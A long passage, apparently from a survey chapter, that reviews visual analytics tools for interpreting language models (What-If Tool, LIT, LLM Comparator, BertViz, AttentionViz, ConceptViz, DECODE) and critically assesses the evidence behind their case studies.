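Some of LIT's designers had already built the What-If Tool, which is general because it leaves out the network's internals. It passes examples to a model and displays the predictions. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates it on two models that predict from census data whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. A scatter plot shows each person's score from one model against their score from the other, so people on whom the models disagree lie far from the diagonal. The user can click on one of them, change a value such as capital gains, and see whether the predictions change. The tool can also find the most similar person in the dataset with a different prediction and highlight how the two differ.

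Developers can't always get access to a model's internals, and in usability studies people disliked writing the model-specific code needed to display them. A tool that handles only inputs and outputs avoids both problems, but it can't help anyone find the layer where a mistake arises. Wexler and colleagues recruited four teams and eight individuals at Google, who used a prototype in their daily work for two to three weeks. The sessions with ActiVis lasted only 60 minutes.

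LIT can also display a model's internal values if the developer makes them available. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presented LIT at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, whereas the What-If Tool had appeared in TVCG, a visualization journal. Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* describes LIT as joint work by Google's Language team and its People + AI Research group (PAIR).

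LIT's design still draws heavily on visualization research. Sebastian Gehrmann, one of its designers, had worked on LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis. The views are coordinated, so when a user selects a cluster in a projection, the metrics table recalculates the model's accuracy for that cluster. Users can also duplicate the displays to compare two models on the same example, or one model on two examples.

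### Models, datasets and three kinds of analysis

Tenney and colleagues divide the program into components that developers can write and replace separately:

| Component | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Takes examples and returns predictions, plus any internal values the developer exposes | A classifier of film reviews |
| Dataset | Supplies a list of examples | Reviews with their correct labels |
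| Interpreter | Runs an analysis on a model and some examples | Scores for each word's importance |
| Generator | Makes new examples out of existing ones | Replacing "great" with "terrible" |
| Metric | Computes summary scores for a group of examples | Accuracy |

This division reduces the amount of code. If eight analysis methods each needed separate code for each of ten models, developers would write 80 pieces of code. With LIT they write ten wrappers and eight methods, as long as each model returns the values that the methods need. The server also stores predictions, so several components can use them without running the model again.

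The built-in generators all change the input. They can swap words, paraphrase a sentence by translating it into another language and back, or search for small changes that make the model fail. The 2020 version had no built-in way to hold a neuron at zero, so users could test counterfactual inputs but could not intervene on the model's neurons.

### From declared fields to panels

LIT uses a specification, or spec, to match analyses to models. Developers provide the spec, which lists the fields in each example or prediction and gives each field a type. The types describe meaning as well as format. For example, a film review and its label are both strings of characters, but a program that paraphrases text should change only the review.

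PAIR's *LIT Python API*, the tool's documentation, uses the example of a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Each entry in the dataset has four fields: premise, hypothesis, label and genre. In one entry, the premise is "Buffet and a la carte available" and the hypothesis is "It has a buffet". The label gives the correct answer, entailment, and the genre shows that the text comes from travel writing.

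The model's input spec requires a premise and a hypothesis. The dataset has both fields, so LIT accepts the combination. The output spec declares a field called "probas", which holds the probabilities of three classes. For this example they are 0.967, 0.024 and 0.009.

LIT uses two attributes to interpret these numbers. The "vocab" attribute lists the classes in order as entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the "parent" attribute identifies "label" as the field with the correct answer. LIT can therefore determine that the model predicted entailment and was right.

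Each panel contains a function that checks whether any loaded model and dataset have the fields it needs. If not, LIT hides the panel. For this classifier, the developer's declarations have these effects:

| Declared fields | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis, as text | A table of examples, an editor and generators that change words |
| Genre, as a category | Accuracy for each genre, although the model never reads this field |
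| Class probabilities, linked to the correct label | Predictions, metrics and a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model gave each prediction for each correct label |
| An activation vector for each example | A projection of the dataset |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) and their gradients | A heatmap of each token's importance |
| Attention weights | A display of attention for each layer |

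The first three rows require nothing from inside the network. A developer can start with those and add the others later without changing the interface. One drawback is that panels appear, disappear and move when the user switches between models with different fields.

The checks can't verify that a declaration is true. If the developer listed the classes in the model's spec in reverse order, LIT would treat 0.967 as the probability of contradiction and count a correct answer as wrong. LIT has an optional test that compares values with their declared types, but it wouldn't catch this error because three probabilities have the right type in any order. Similarly, the attention panel appears because the weights are available, and its presence doesn't show whether attention explains a prediction.

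Because the spec is public, other groups can connect their own software to LIT. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of transformers, does this with a wrapper that declares the most likely next tokens, the vectors at each layer, the attention patterns and the gradients. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.lit package*, LIT uses these declarations to choose the displays. The library's users therefore get a visual interface without designing one.

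### Fifty-six reviews containing "not"

Tenney and colleagues demonstrate LIT with three short case studies. They don't report a user study.

In the first, Tenney and colleagues tested how well a classifier of film reviews handles negation. The classifier is based on BERT, an early transformer. They searched the test data for the word "not" and found 56 examples, all of which the model had classified correctly.

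They then examined one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The heatmap marked "not" and "ultimate" as important. When they deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they restored it and replaced "ultimate" with "worst", the prediction was mildly positive.

The edits show that the model's answer for this sentence depends on "not" and the word it modifies. This is better evidence than the heatmap, which only suggested what to change. The perfect score on 56 reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that got 5% of such reviews wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 56 right. Some reviews may also contain other words that reveal the answer, so a model could ignore "not" and still be correct. Deleting "not" from all 56 and counting how many predictions changed would be a better test. The search also misses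 negations such as "never".

### Pronouns and occupations

The next case study is about coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Tenney and colleagues used Winogender, a dataset of sentences that each contain an occupation, another person and a pronoun. A sentence of this type is "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair", where "she" is the technician. Versions of the same sentence differ only in the pronoun.

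They selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women, then kept the sentences where the pronoun refers to the person with that occupation. The model found the right person 83% of the time for male pronouns but only 37.5% of the time for female ones.

This is the strongest of the three results, because it covers a whole group of sentences and the comparison changes only one word. It shows that the model's accuracy depends on the pronoun's gender, in line with the stereotype. It doesn't show whether the model learned this from the text used for its general training or from the labelled examples for this task, which an engineer would need to know before trying to fix it.

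The metrics table could also help check whether the model tends to connect "she" with the customer. If it does, it should do better on female pronouns when the customer is the right answer. A model that handled female pronouns badly in general would do poorly on those sentences too.

### A false phrase in a summary

In the last case study, Tenney and colleagues followed roughly the same debugging steps as Seq2Seq-Vis. They chose a news summary that had a middling score and was written by T5, a transformer that generates text. The summary wrongly said that the cricketer Alastair Cook had been replaced as captain "by" a former captain. A display of the model's predictions showed that T5 had given "by" a probability of 28.7%.

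Tenney and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data by searching for examples whose decoder vectors were close to the one at this point in the summary. The 25 examples LIT returned contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times. They think this suggests that the training data had given the model a strong tendency to produce the false phrase.

That explanation remains a guess. The search finds examples that the model represents similarly, so many of them would probably be about captains whether or not they caused the error. It would help to compare the counts with those for a correct summary of a similar article. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to remove or change these examples, retrain the model and see whether the phrase disappears. The 28.7% probability is high for one token among thousands, but the model gave more than 70% to other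 tokens.

### Limits in 2020 and what changed

The 2020 interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once. LIT was a tool for evaluating models, so it couldn't monitor training. An engineer with a stalled training run, like the one in the CNNVis case study, could only load saved versions of the network and compare them.

The third limit arose because LIT was not tied to any particular neural network software. Developers therefore had to write extra code for attribution methods that have to change values inside the model. One such method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients at many points between an empty input and the real one, so the program has to feed artificial word vectors into the network.

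*LIT website with demos and LIT version 0.2 released* (Wexler, 2020) announced support for integrated gradients within months. But according to the documentation, the model must still accept word vectors as input as well as return them, so the model's developer still has to do part of the work.

Version 0.4 of the tool added preliminary support for images and tables of data. It also let users set separate classification thresholds for different groups under a chosen definition of fairness, a feature the What-If Tool had offered earlier. In December 2022, Wang (2022), in *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool*, announced that the L in LIT now stood for "Learning".

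According to PAIR's *Releases*, that version also performed better on datasets of up to 100,000 examples. PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 examples, depending on the computers involved, and says projections may be slow on older machines with more than a few thousand points. LIT is still mainly a tool for finished models, and it needs predictions for the whole dataset before the interface opens, which can take a long time with a large model.

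### Debugging a prompt

Generative models produce long answers instead of choosing from a few labels, and their prompts may contain thousands of tokens. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a module that LIT added for these models in version 1.1. The paper uses "salience" to mean attribution. The user selects part of the model's answer, and the module colours the earlier text by its importance to that part.

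The calculation starts with the loss on the selected tokens $T$, which is low when the model considers them likely:

$$L = -\sum_{t \in T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is all the text before token $t$, including the prompt. Each earlier token $i$ enters the network as a vector $e_i$. The gradient $\partial L / \partial e_i$ measures how quickly the loss responds to tiny changes in that vector. One of the module's two methods uses the length of the gradient as the score, and the other multiplies the gradient by the vector itself:

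$$\text{norm}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2 \qquad \text{product}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

For a token with the vector (1, −1) and the gradient (3, 4), the norm is 5 and the product is 3 − 4 = −1. The norm measures only the strength of the response, while the product also has a sign. Both are fast enough for interactive use because they need a single pass through the model and its gradients.

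Scores for thousands of tokens would be hard to read, so users can add them up by word, sentence or paragraph. This favours long passages when the scores are norms, which are never negative. For example, twenty tokens that each score 0.1 add up to 2, more than one decisive word with a score of 1.5. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long passages may look too important, but say that informal use suggests this isn't a major problem.

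One example is a prompt for recommending dishes, with three sample recommendations followed by a new customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. The model suggests that quiche Lorraine is "worth trying". A developer selects this sentence, and the heatmap highlights a line in the sample about onion soup. The line correctly notes that the customer dislikes onions, but the next line recommends the soup anyway. The developer corrects the sample and runs the prompt again.

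The heatmap led the developer to the right sample, although it highlighted the line before the mistake. With only three samples, careful proofreading would have found the mistake too. The method should save more time on prompts with dozens of samples, but the example doesn't test this. After the developer corrected the mistake and added an instruction about dietary restrictions, the model gave a better answer, "Not suitable for you". Tenney and colleagues don't report what it recommended after the correction alone.

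A second example shows how a heatmap can mislead. A model gets a school arithmetic problem wrong, and its salience is spread evenly over the numbers in the earlier answers. When the developer removes some calculation notes from the prompt, the salience becomes concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the model still gets the answer wrong. Tenney and colleagues accept that most salience methods don't predict how a model will behave after a change, and recommend using them as a guide to what to edit.

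The module works with models such as GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, whose weights developers can download. Version 1.3, which SourceForge (2024) dates to October 2024, extended LIT's prompt debugging to Google's Gemini and made LIT easier to run on Google's cloud service. Computing gradient scores still requires access to the network, so someone who can only send text to a model and read the reply can edit the prompt and compare answers but can't produce these heatmaps.

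As of July 2026, the latest release on the package index was a small update from December 2024, listed in Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024).

### Comparing two language models

Developers who train a new version of a language model usually want to know whether it is better than the old one. Long answers rarely have a single correct version, so companies often use another language model as a judge. The judge model takes two answers to the same prompt and outputs a rating of which is better, with a reason. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual analytics system for these results. Minsuk Kahng had earlier led the work on ActiVis.

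The team spoke informally with more than 20 people at Google over a year. Most of them loaded the ratings into spreadsheets, where long texts are hard to read, and switched to other software to calculate averages. LLM Comparator links a table of individual answers to charts of the whole set beside it, much as ActiVis linked single examples to averages for subsets.

The judge's ratings run from 1.5, when model A is much better, to −1.5, when model B is much better. Because the ratings vary from one attempt to the next, developers usually repeat them and take the average. Under one common rule, an average above 0.3 is a win for A, an average below −0.3 is a win for B, and anything between is a tie. If four ratings are 1 and two are −1.5, the average is (4 − 3) / 6, or about 0.17, which counts as a tie even though four of the six ratings favour A.

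The charts address three questions:

- **When is A better?** Win rates for each type of prompt, such as coding or email writing.
- **Why did the judge prefer it?** Groups of similar reasons, such as "is more concise", with counts for each model.
- **How do the answers differ?** Phrases that one model uses far more often, and measures that users define themselves, such as the number of words.

The reasons need the most caution. They are the judge's stated grounds for a rating and don't explain how either model produced its answer. Language models also summarize the reasons and label the groups. When ratings conflict, the summary covers only the reasons on the winning side. Kahng and colleagues warn that the grouping can contain errors. But users can check some reasons directly. If the judge often calls B more concise, a word count will show whether B's answers are shorter.

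Six Google employees tried the system for about 45 minutes each on evaluations they had recently run. One participant read individual answers first because the judge isn't always right. They noticed that the new model answered a coding question with code alone, while the old one added an explanation. They then filtered for coding prompts and found several similar cases, and "Provide clear explanations" appeared much more often among the reasons for preferring the old model.

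Another searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to find refusals. A third started from a type of prompt with an unusually high win rate, moved on to reasons about conciseness, and used a word count to find answers that were too short.

The participants found these patterns in their own data, which makes the study more convincing than a demonstration by the designers. But some had used earlier versions of the system, and Kahng and colleagues don't compare it with spreadsheets or report whether any model improved as a result. They had already connected the system to the evaluation software of large teams at Google, where it gained over 400 users in three months. By August 2026, PAIR had archived the system's public code on GitHub, making it read-only, while LIT's code remained open to changes.

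## Systems for transformers and large language models

LIT can display a transformer's attention weights, but a transformer has many more weights of this kind than the translation models shown in Seq2Seq-Vis, because each layer contains several attention heads that compute their own weights in parallel. The first visual analytics systems for transformers displayed these weights. Later systems compared the words that models predict, and the newest ones show features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's activations.

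### Attention, from lines to dots

For each token, a head computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. As in the translation models, the attention weights come from a softmax over dot products, here between one token's query and the keys of the tokens it can attend to. Before applying the softmax, the head divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key vector.

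*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which displays attention weights at three scales. The view of a single head shows the sentence in two columns, with thicker lines between tokens for larger weights. An overview shows a thumbnail of every head, arranged by layer. The most detailed view shows the entry-by-entry product of a query and a key, so users can see which entries produce a large weight.

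In one example, GPT-2 read "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by either "She" or "He". In its continuations, "She" referred to the nurse and "He" to the doctor. In one attention head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", which Vig presents as a possible source of bias. But the attention lines in BertViz don't show that this head caused the continuations. Testing that would require switching the head off, which the 2019 version of BertViz couldn't do.

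An attention line also doesn't show what information the vector at its far end contains. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, therefore combined attention lines with the neighbour search from Seq2Seq-Vis. They hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and let BERT fill the gap. exBERT then searched *The Wizard of Oz*, which they had annotated with grammatical labels, for the 50 tokens whose vectors were most similar to the one at the gap. In an early layer, the matches were mostly punctuation and words like "the". By layer 6 most were verbs, and the final layer predicted verbs such as "see" and "hear".

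Hoover and colleagues also searched with all the heads of layer 5 combined. In 18 of the 50 matches, the strongest attention went to the verb's direct object. No single head showed this pattern, so a user who clicked through the heads one by one would have missed it.

There are also too many attention heads to click through. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one input produces 384 patterns, each with a weight for every pair of tokens. A text of 10 tokens produces 38,400 weights, and one of 500 produces 96 million. For long texts, a thumbnail can still show a pattern's coarse shape, but the individual lines are too dense to follow.

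In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced most of the lines between tokens with dots. Each token gets one dot for its query and one for its key, and t-SNE, UMAP or PCA places the dots on a map. A map holds about 10,000 dots from 200 sentences. The models they studied have 12 layers of 12 heads, and all 144 maps, one per head, fit on one screen.

A query and a key whose dots lie close together should have a large attention weight, but queries and keys often form separate clouds. Yeh and colleagues bring the clouds together by adding the same vector $v$ to every key in a head. This doesn't change the attention weights, because $q \cdot (k_j + v) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v$, and the term $q \cdot v$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. For example, the query (2, 1) has dot products of 2 and 1 with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding (3, 3) to both keys changes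 the dot products to 11 and 10. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the weights are 73% and 27% both times, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$.

Distance tracks attention fairly closely. The average rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product was −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. But a map mixes many sentences, so a query can lie right beside a key from another sentence, which it can't attend to.

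Some of BERT's maps were spiral-shaped. Yeh and colleagues coloured the dots by position in the sentence and saw the colour change steadily along the spiral. They then checked individual sentences and confirmed that tokens in these heads attend to the next token. In many GPT-2 heads, most attention went to the first token, and two of the experts they interviewed noticed this on their own.

AttentionViz can draw lines within a head for only each token's two largest attention weights. When the team drew all the weights between the patches of an image, the result was often "overcrowded" and "inscrutable". One expert worried that seeing all the heads at once might be overwhelming. Another, who knew how t-SNE and UMAP distort distances, asked how to tell whether the shapes in the plots could be trusted.

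### Comparing predictions

Researchers had also disputed whether attention explains a model's answers at all. *KnowledgeVIS* (Coscia and Endert, 2024) compares a model's answers to many similar prompts instead of showing its internals. It works with BERT and related models, which learn by filling in missing words. The user writes a sentence with a blank and lists words to swap in elsewhere in the sentence, and the program collects the most likely fillers for each version.

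KnowledgeVIS has a heat map with a row for each filler and a column for each prompt, and each cell is shaded by probability. Another view lists the fillers under each prompt and connects those that appear under more than one. In a scatter plot, fillers lie closer to the prompts that make them more likely. KnowledgeVIS also groups fillers by meaning using WordNet, a dictionary that files words under broader terms. The system names each group after the narrowest term that covers all its words, so "red" and "blue" would go under "color".

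Coscia and Endert used it to compare two models trained on scientific text. They reworded medical questions as sentences with a blank for the models to fill. PubMedBERT's answers depended on key words. "Long" led to "expensive", "dangerous" and "bad", while "short" led to "safe", "convenient" and "simple", even when other phrases changed. SciBERT's answers depended mostly on the phrasing instead. Its answer switched from "recommended" to "not" between two versions of the same question, so testing only one version would have led to the wrong conclusion about what SciBERT had learned.

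The program collects only the top fillers for each prompt, so an empty cell in the heat map can mislead. If the user asks for ten, a word that ranks tenth for one prompt and eleventh for another will have an empty cell for the second, even though its rank barely changed.

LMdiff, which Hendrik Strobelt and colleagues presented in 2021, compares two models on the same text. According to Coscia and Endert, it shows how differently the models rank each token. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (2022) adds that the tool suggests texts worth inspecting. Suppose a general model and a version with extra medical training both process the sentence "The nurse gave him insulin". If "insulin" ranks 90th in the general model and 5th in the medical one, while the other words' ranks barely differ, the user can see where the training had an effect. Ranks still need checking against probabilities,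 because a move from 900th to 400th place may barely change a word's probability, while a move from first to second may change it a lot.

Both tools compare single words, but current models write long answers that can differ each time. *Beyond One Output* (2026) visualizes and compares whole distributions of generated texts, and *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) aggregates many sampled paths to show hidden bias.

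### Features instead of neurons

Comparing outputs can show that a model treats "long" and "short" differently, but not where in the network the difference arises. Single neurons are hard to use for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as some of Summit's channels did. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary:

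$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each feature's direction is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$.

Two neurons can represent three features, for example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could then consist of 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or of 5 units of the third. Training favours the third feature because it needs only one active feature to produce the activation. The first neuron is active for both the first and third features, so its value alone doesn't show which one is present.

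Real feature dictionaries are far too large to read through. Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, so 16,384 features per layer makes 425,984 in total. Researchers therefore use another language model to label each feature by describing what the texts that activate it have in common.

### ConceptViz: from a concept to a feature

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is a system for searching these features by concept. Its designers derived its tasks from published research and existing tools, much as Summit's designers did. GPT-4o mini wrote the feature labels, which come from Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing features.

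In the main example, a user types "plant", and GPT-4o suggests a more precise query that mentions cultivation and agriculture. An embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors, then compares the query with every label.

Next, to help the user choose a layer, ConceptViz counts how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 best-matching labels belong to each layer, ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks. The user picks layer 4.

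A UMAP map shows that layer's features, highlights the matches and marks the query with a red pin. As the user zooms in, 10 broad clusters split into 30 and then 90, each named with typical words from its labels. In a cluster about the environment, the user finds feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics".

To check the label, the user opens a matrix that ranks sample texts vertically by activation and horizontally by similarity to the label. If the label is good, the texts lie near the diagonal. One text has high activation but low similarity, and the user finds that in it, "plant" means a factory. The feature seems to respond to the word itself as well as to vegetation.

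Finally, the user tests the feature on the model. One panel shows how strongly it responds to each token of a text the user enters. Another changes the model's activations while it writes, by adding the feature's direction $d$ with a chosen strength $s$:

$$x' = x + s\,d$$

In the toy example, adding the third feature with strength 2 changes (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). When the user gives Gemma the start of a sentence about entering a beautiful garden, positive strengths add more plants to the continuation, while negative strengths shift it toward the surroundings and feelings.

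This intervention, which LSTMVis and Summit didn't offer, shows that the direction can push the text towards plants. It doesn't show that the model relies on the feature when nobody changes it, because the program subtracts the direction even where the feature was inactive. A garden is also a poor setting for testing whether the feature represents the word "plant" or vegetation, since either would lead to text about plants. Sentences about power stations, or about oaks and ferns without the word "plant", would test this better.

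In another example, the user looks for superheroes and finds feature 6610, which responds to names such as Superman. The user then selects those names and asks for other features that respond to them. One, feature 9638, also responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concludes that it represents characters from entertainment franchises.

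Two experts worked through these examples. Li and colleagues also tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students who had done research with language models, three of them in explainability. After 20 minutes of training, each student spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 on a concept of their own. They then answered ten questions on a 5-point scale, and the average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use ConceptViz again.

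Students with some background rated the system favorably. Li and colleagues don't report how many found a suitable feature or how long they took, and nobody did the same task with another tool. One participant said that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything useful.

### When a language model writes the labels

Summit's users named channels themselves by looking at patches of photos. They could easily get a name wrong, as the experiment with NeuroCartography suggests, but the mistake didn't affect what the program displayed. In ConceptViz, a wrong label affects the search, the choice of layer and the feature's position on the map. If GPT-4o mini had described feature 983 as "industrial buildings", a search for vegetation would probably have missed it, and the user would have had no reason to look for it.

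The map in ConceptViz can also mislead users about the model, because it places features by the meaning of their labels. Two features with the same label appear in the same spot even if their directions in the network are unrelated. A cluster of food features therefore shows that GPT-4o mini wrote similar descriptions for them, but Gemma may not represent foods in similar ways.

The matrix can expose wrong labels, but it also depends on an embedding model. For example, a feature might respond to any word that begins with "sta". The correct label would describe spelling, so its meaning would be no closer to a text about stations than to one about soup. The texts would probably scatter across the matrix as if the label were wrong.

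In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the labels only to choose features, and position them using the features' own vectors. They argue that a map of every feature is cluttered and distorted, and that many features are of low quality. Their system starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and displays only features whose labels are similar enough to a concept on the list.

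Beside a UMAP map, it draws a graph called a ball mapper. The program picks features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each until the balls cover every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. For example, if four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 5, balls of radius 1.5 around 0, 2 and 5 cover them all. The balls around 0 and 2 both contain the point at 1, so an edge joins their nodes. The node for the ball around 5 has no edges.

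Since the program measures distances in the original space, features in the same ball are close together in that space. Two features for music albums were nearest neighbours there, but UMAP had distorted the distance between them. A node with features for sugar, honey and bees lay on the border between food and animals. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed in early layers and separated in later ones.

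The graph has a weakness too, because its connections depend on the chosen radius. In the example above, a radius of 3 connects everything and a radius of 0.9 connects nothing. Yan and colleagues report that in the middle layers the graph shows several small clusters where UMAP shows two large ones. By default, however, their program shrinks the balls until none holds more than five features, which could itself break up larger clusters. They did not test the system with participants, and they acknowledge that the system still depends on the quality of the labels.

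### DECODE: finding the labels that fail

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) focuses its display on the labels. Researchers often use a language model both to write labels and to score them, so people may not notice errors. Kim and colleagues also wanted to separate bad labels from bad features, because the remedies differ. Changing the instructions for the model that writes the labels won't help if the feature has no consistent meaning.

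Experts who use DECODE put every feature into one of five categories:

| Category | What the expert finds | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Autoencoder |
| Noisy activation | The texts that activate the feature have no common pattern | Autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared spelling or word form | Label writer |
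| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | Label writer |
| Well-explained | The labels fit the texts | None |

They start with pairs of features with similar directions. One expert compared a feature that responded to "station", "static" and "Stanford" with another that responded only to "state". The first seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", so the expert called the split incoherent. Each feature's label was accurate, and the expert noticed the problem only when reading the two sets of texts side by side.

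For single features, DECODE shows 20 texts, chosen to include weak as well as strong activations, and labels from three language models: Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini. It splits the labels into phrases and groups similar ones. Each model's phrases share a total weight of 1. If $m_k$ models contributed to group $k$ and its phrases have a total weight of $w_k$, the agreement among the three models is

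$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{m_k - 1}{2}\,w_k$$

Suppose each model writes two phrases. One group has a phrase from each of the three models, another has phrases from two, and one phrase is left over. The groups contribute 1.5 and 0.5, so agreement is 2/3. Kim and colleagues note that the models may agree because they share a bias. DECODE therefore also shows scores for how well each label separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't, or the right tokens from the wrong ones, though Llama does the judging for two of the three scores.

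An expert cannot inspect all 16,384 features by hand, so DECODE trains a classifier on the expert's decisions and uses it to label the rest. It first suggests typical cases for the expert to inspect, then cases where the classifier has low confidence, and finally cases that other classifiers label differently.

Three interpretability researchers used DECODE on one layer of Gemma-2-9b. Each worked for about two hours and made 138 to 168 decisions. To judge the results, one of the system's designers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, categorized the 233 features that at least one expert had assigned by hand to a final category. Kim and colleagues then calculated macro-F1, which combines the share of assignments that were correct and the share of true cases that were found for each category, then averages over the five categories. A perfect score is 1.

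| Who assigned the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules based on the automatic scores | 0.36 |
| One expert and the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

A single expert did barely better than the fixed rules overall, but the experts caught between 67% and 87% of the noisy features, while the rules caught only 10%. The rules marked 58% of the noisy features as well explained. For someone who wants to build on features with reliable labels, this difference matters more than the overall result.

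The classifier's decisions scored between 0.23 and 0.29, while the experts' own decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65. The 233 test features included many ambiguous ones, so the classifier may do better on the other 16,151. But the 0.62 for three experts is little evidence of how good the results are for those other features, because at least one expert had made a decision on every test feature. The reference categories are also one designer's judgement, formed after reading a language model's reasons.

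At the end of all three sessions, noisy activation was the most common fault, affecting 43% to 46% of all features. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the autoencoder rather than the labels. The experts' manual decisions are consistent with this, as they marked 61 features as noisy and 20 as having labels that missed something. These results come from one autoencoder on one layer, and the experts disagreed about how strict to be when deciding whether a feature was noisy or well explained.

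The order in which people read the evidence also mattered. One expert read the models' phrases before the texts. For a feature whose main phrase was "missing", this expert looked for that idea, found few examples and rejected the labels. The expert later noticed expressions such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, then did the same for two other features. The two experts who read the texts first made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend that systems make users look at the texts before any labels.

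Users can't follow this advice in ConceptViz's main workflow, because they find features by searching the labels. They can instead search for features that respond to the same words. For example, a user can select "Superman" and "Batman" in a sentence, see which features respond, and read their labels afterwards.

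## What surveys of the field found

The designers of ConceptViz and DECODE each tested their own system on a few people. Surveys cover dozens or hundreds of such papers, so they can show what kind of evidence researchers in the field usually offer. Most surveys sort the systems by purpose, audience or stage of work, but Subramonyam and Hullman read 52 papers closely to find out whether the evidence supported the claims.

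### Sorting the systems

For their 2018 survey, Hohman and colleagues searched leading venues in visualization and machine learning. Much of the work had appeared only in workshops, so they included workshop papers too, along with preprints and company research blogs. Their main table lists 38 works, nine of them from TVCG. Kahng and Chau, two of the survey's four authors, had also designed ActiVis.

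One survey sorted the works by six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. ActiVis, for example, helps engineers (who) interpret a network (why) by comparing activations (what) in a matrix and a projection (how) after training (when), for text classification (where). The most common reason for building a system was to understand how a network makes decisions, and most of the work dealt with convolutional networks and images. Visualization papers commonly demonstrated a system through example uses, and some added a user study. Most papers from the AI communities had no user study.

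These categories depend on judgement. Hohman and colleagues discuss ActiVis and LSTMVis as tools for "model users", whom they describe as neural network novices. But the people who tested ActiVis were analysing their own models, and the designers of LSTMVis built it first for architects, who know networks well. Hohman and colleagues allow a tool to serve several groups, but another reader could easily have sorted these two differently.

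Sacha and colleagues took a more formal approach and published an ontology, a fixed vocabulary of processes and the relations between them, for the ways visualization can assist machine learning. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) reuses its four stages of development: preparing the data, preparing the learning process, training the model and evaluating it. The ontology also separates processes into three types by the part a person plays. In the first, a person's input controls the computation, as when an engineer chooses the number of clusters. In the second, the program produces something for a person to read, such as a drawing of the clusters. The third consists of steps designed for human interaction that are hard to break down further, such as judging whether two clusters belong together.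 Researchers can use this vocabulary to describe where a person takes part, but not how much that person improves the model.

Yuan and colleagues collected 259 papers published in visualization journals and at visualization conferences between 2010 and 2020. According to *Visualization of Machine Learning Models through Their Spatial and Temporal Listeners* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Yuan and colleagues grouped techniques by whether they are used before, during or after training. For example, users correct labels before training, watch the loss fall during training, and study a classifier's errors after training.

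La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, analysed more than 60 papers along 38 dimensions. They aimed to show how mature the systems were and how easily people could integrate them into their work, and to give deep learning practitioners a collection of solutions ready for use. They call the systems' advantages "undeniable" because the systems help experts design, understand and correct models. But they also note that the systems use a limited set of explanation methods, that it's unclear how far people can trust them, and that the frameworks of the different research communities have no standard interface. Without one, each new user may have to write connecting code before they can use a system. They also want more systems for end users, and more that let people test an explanation by changing the input or the model's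 internals.

### Which papers Subramonyam and Hullman read

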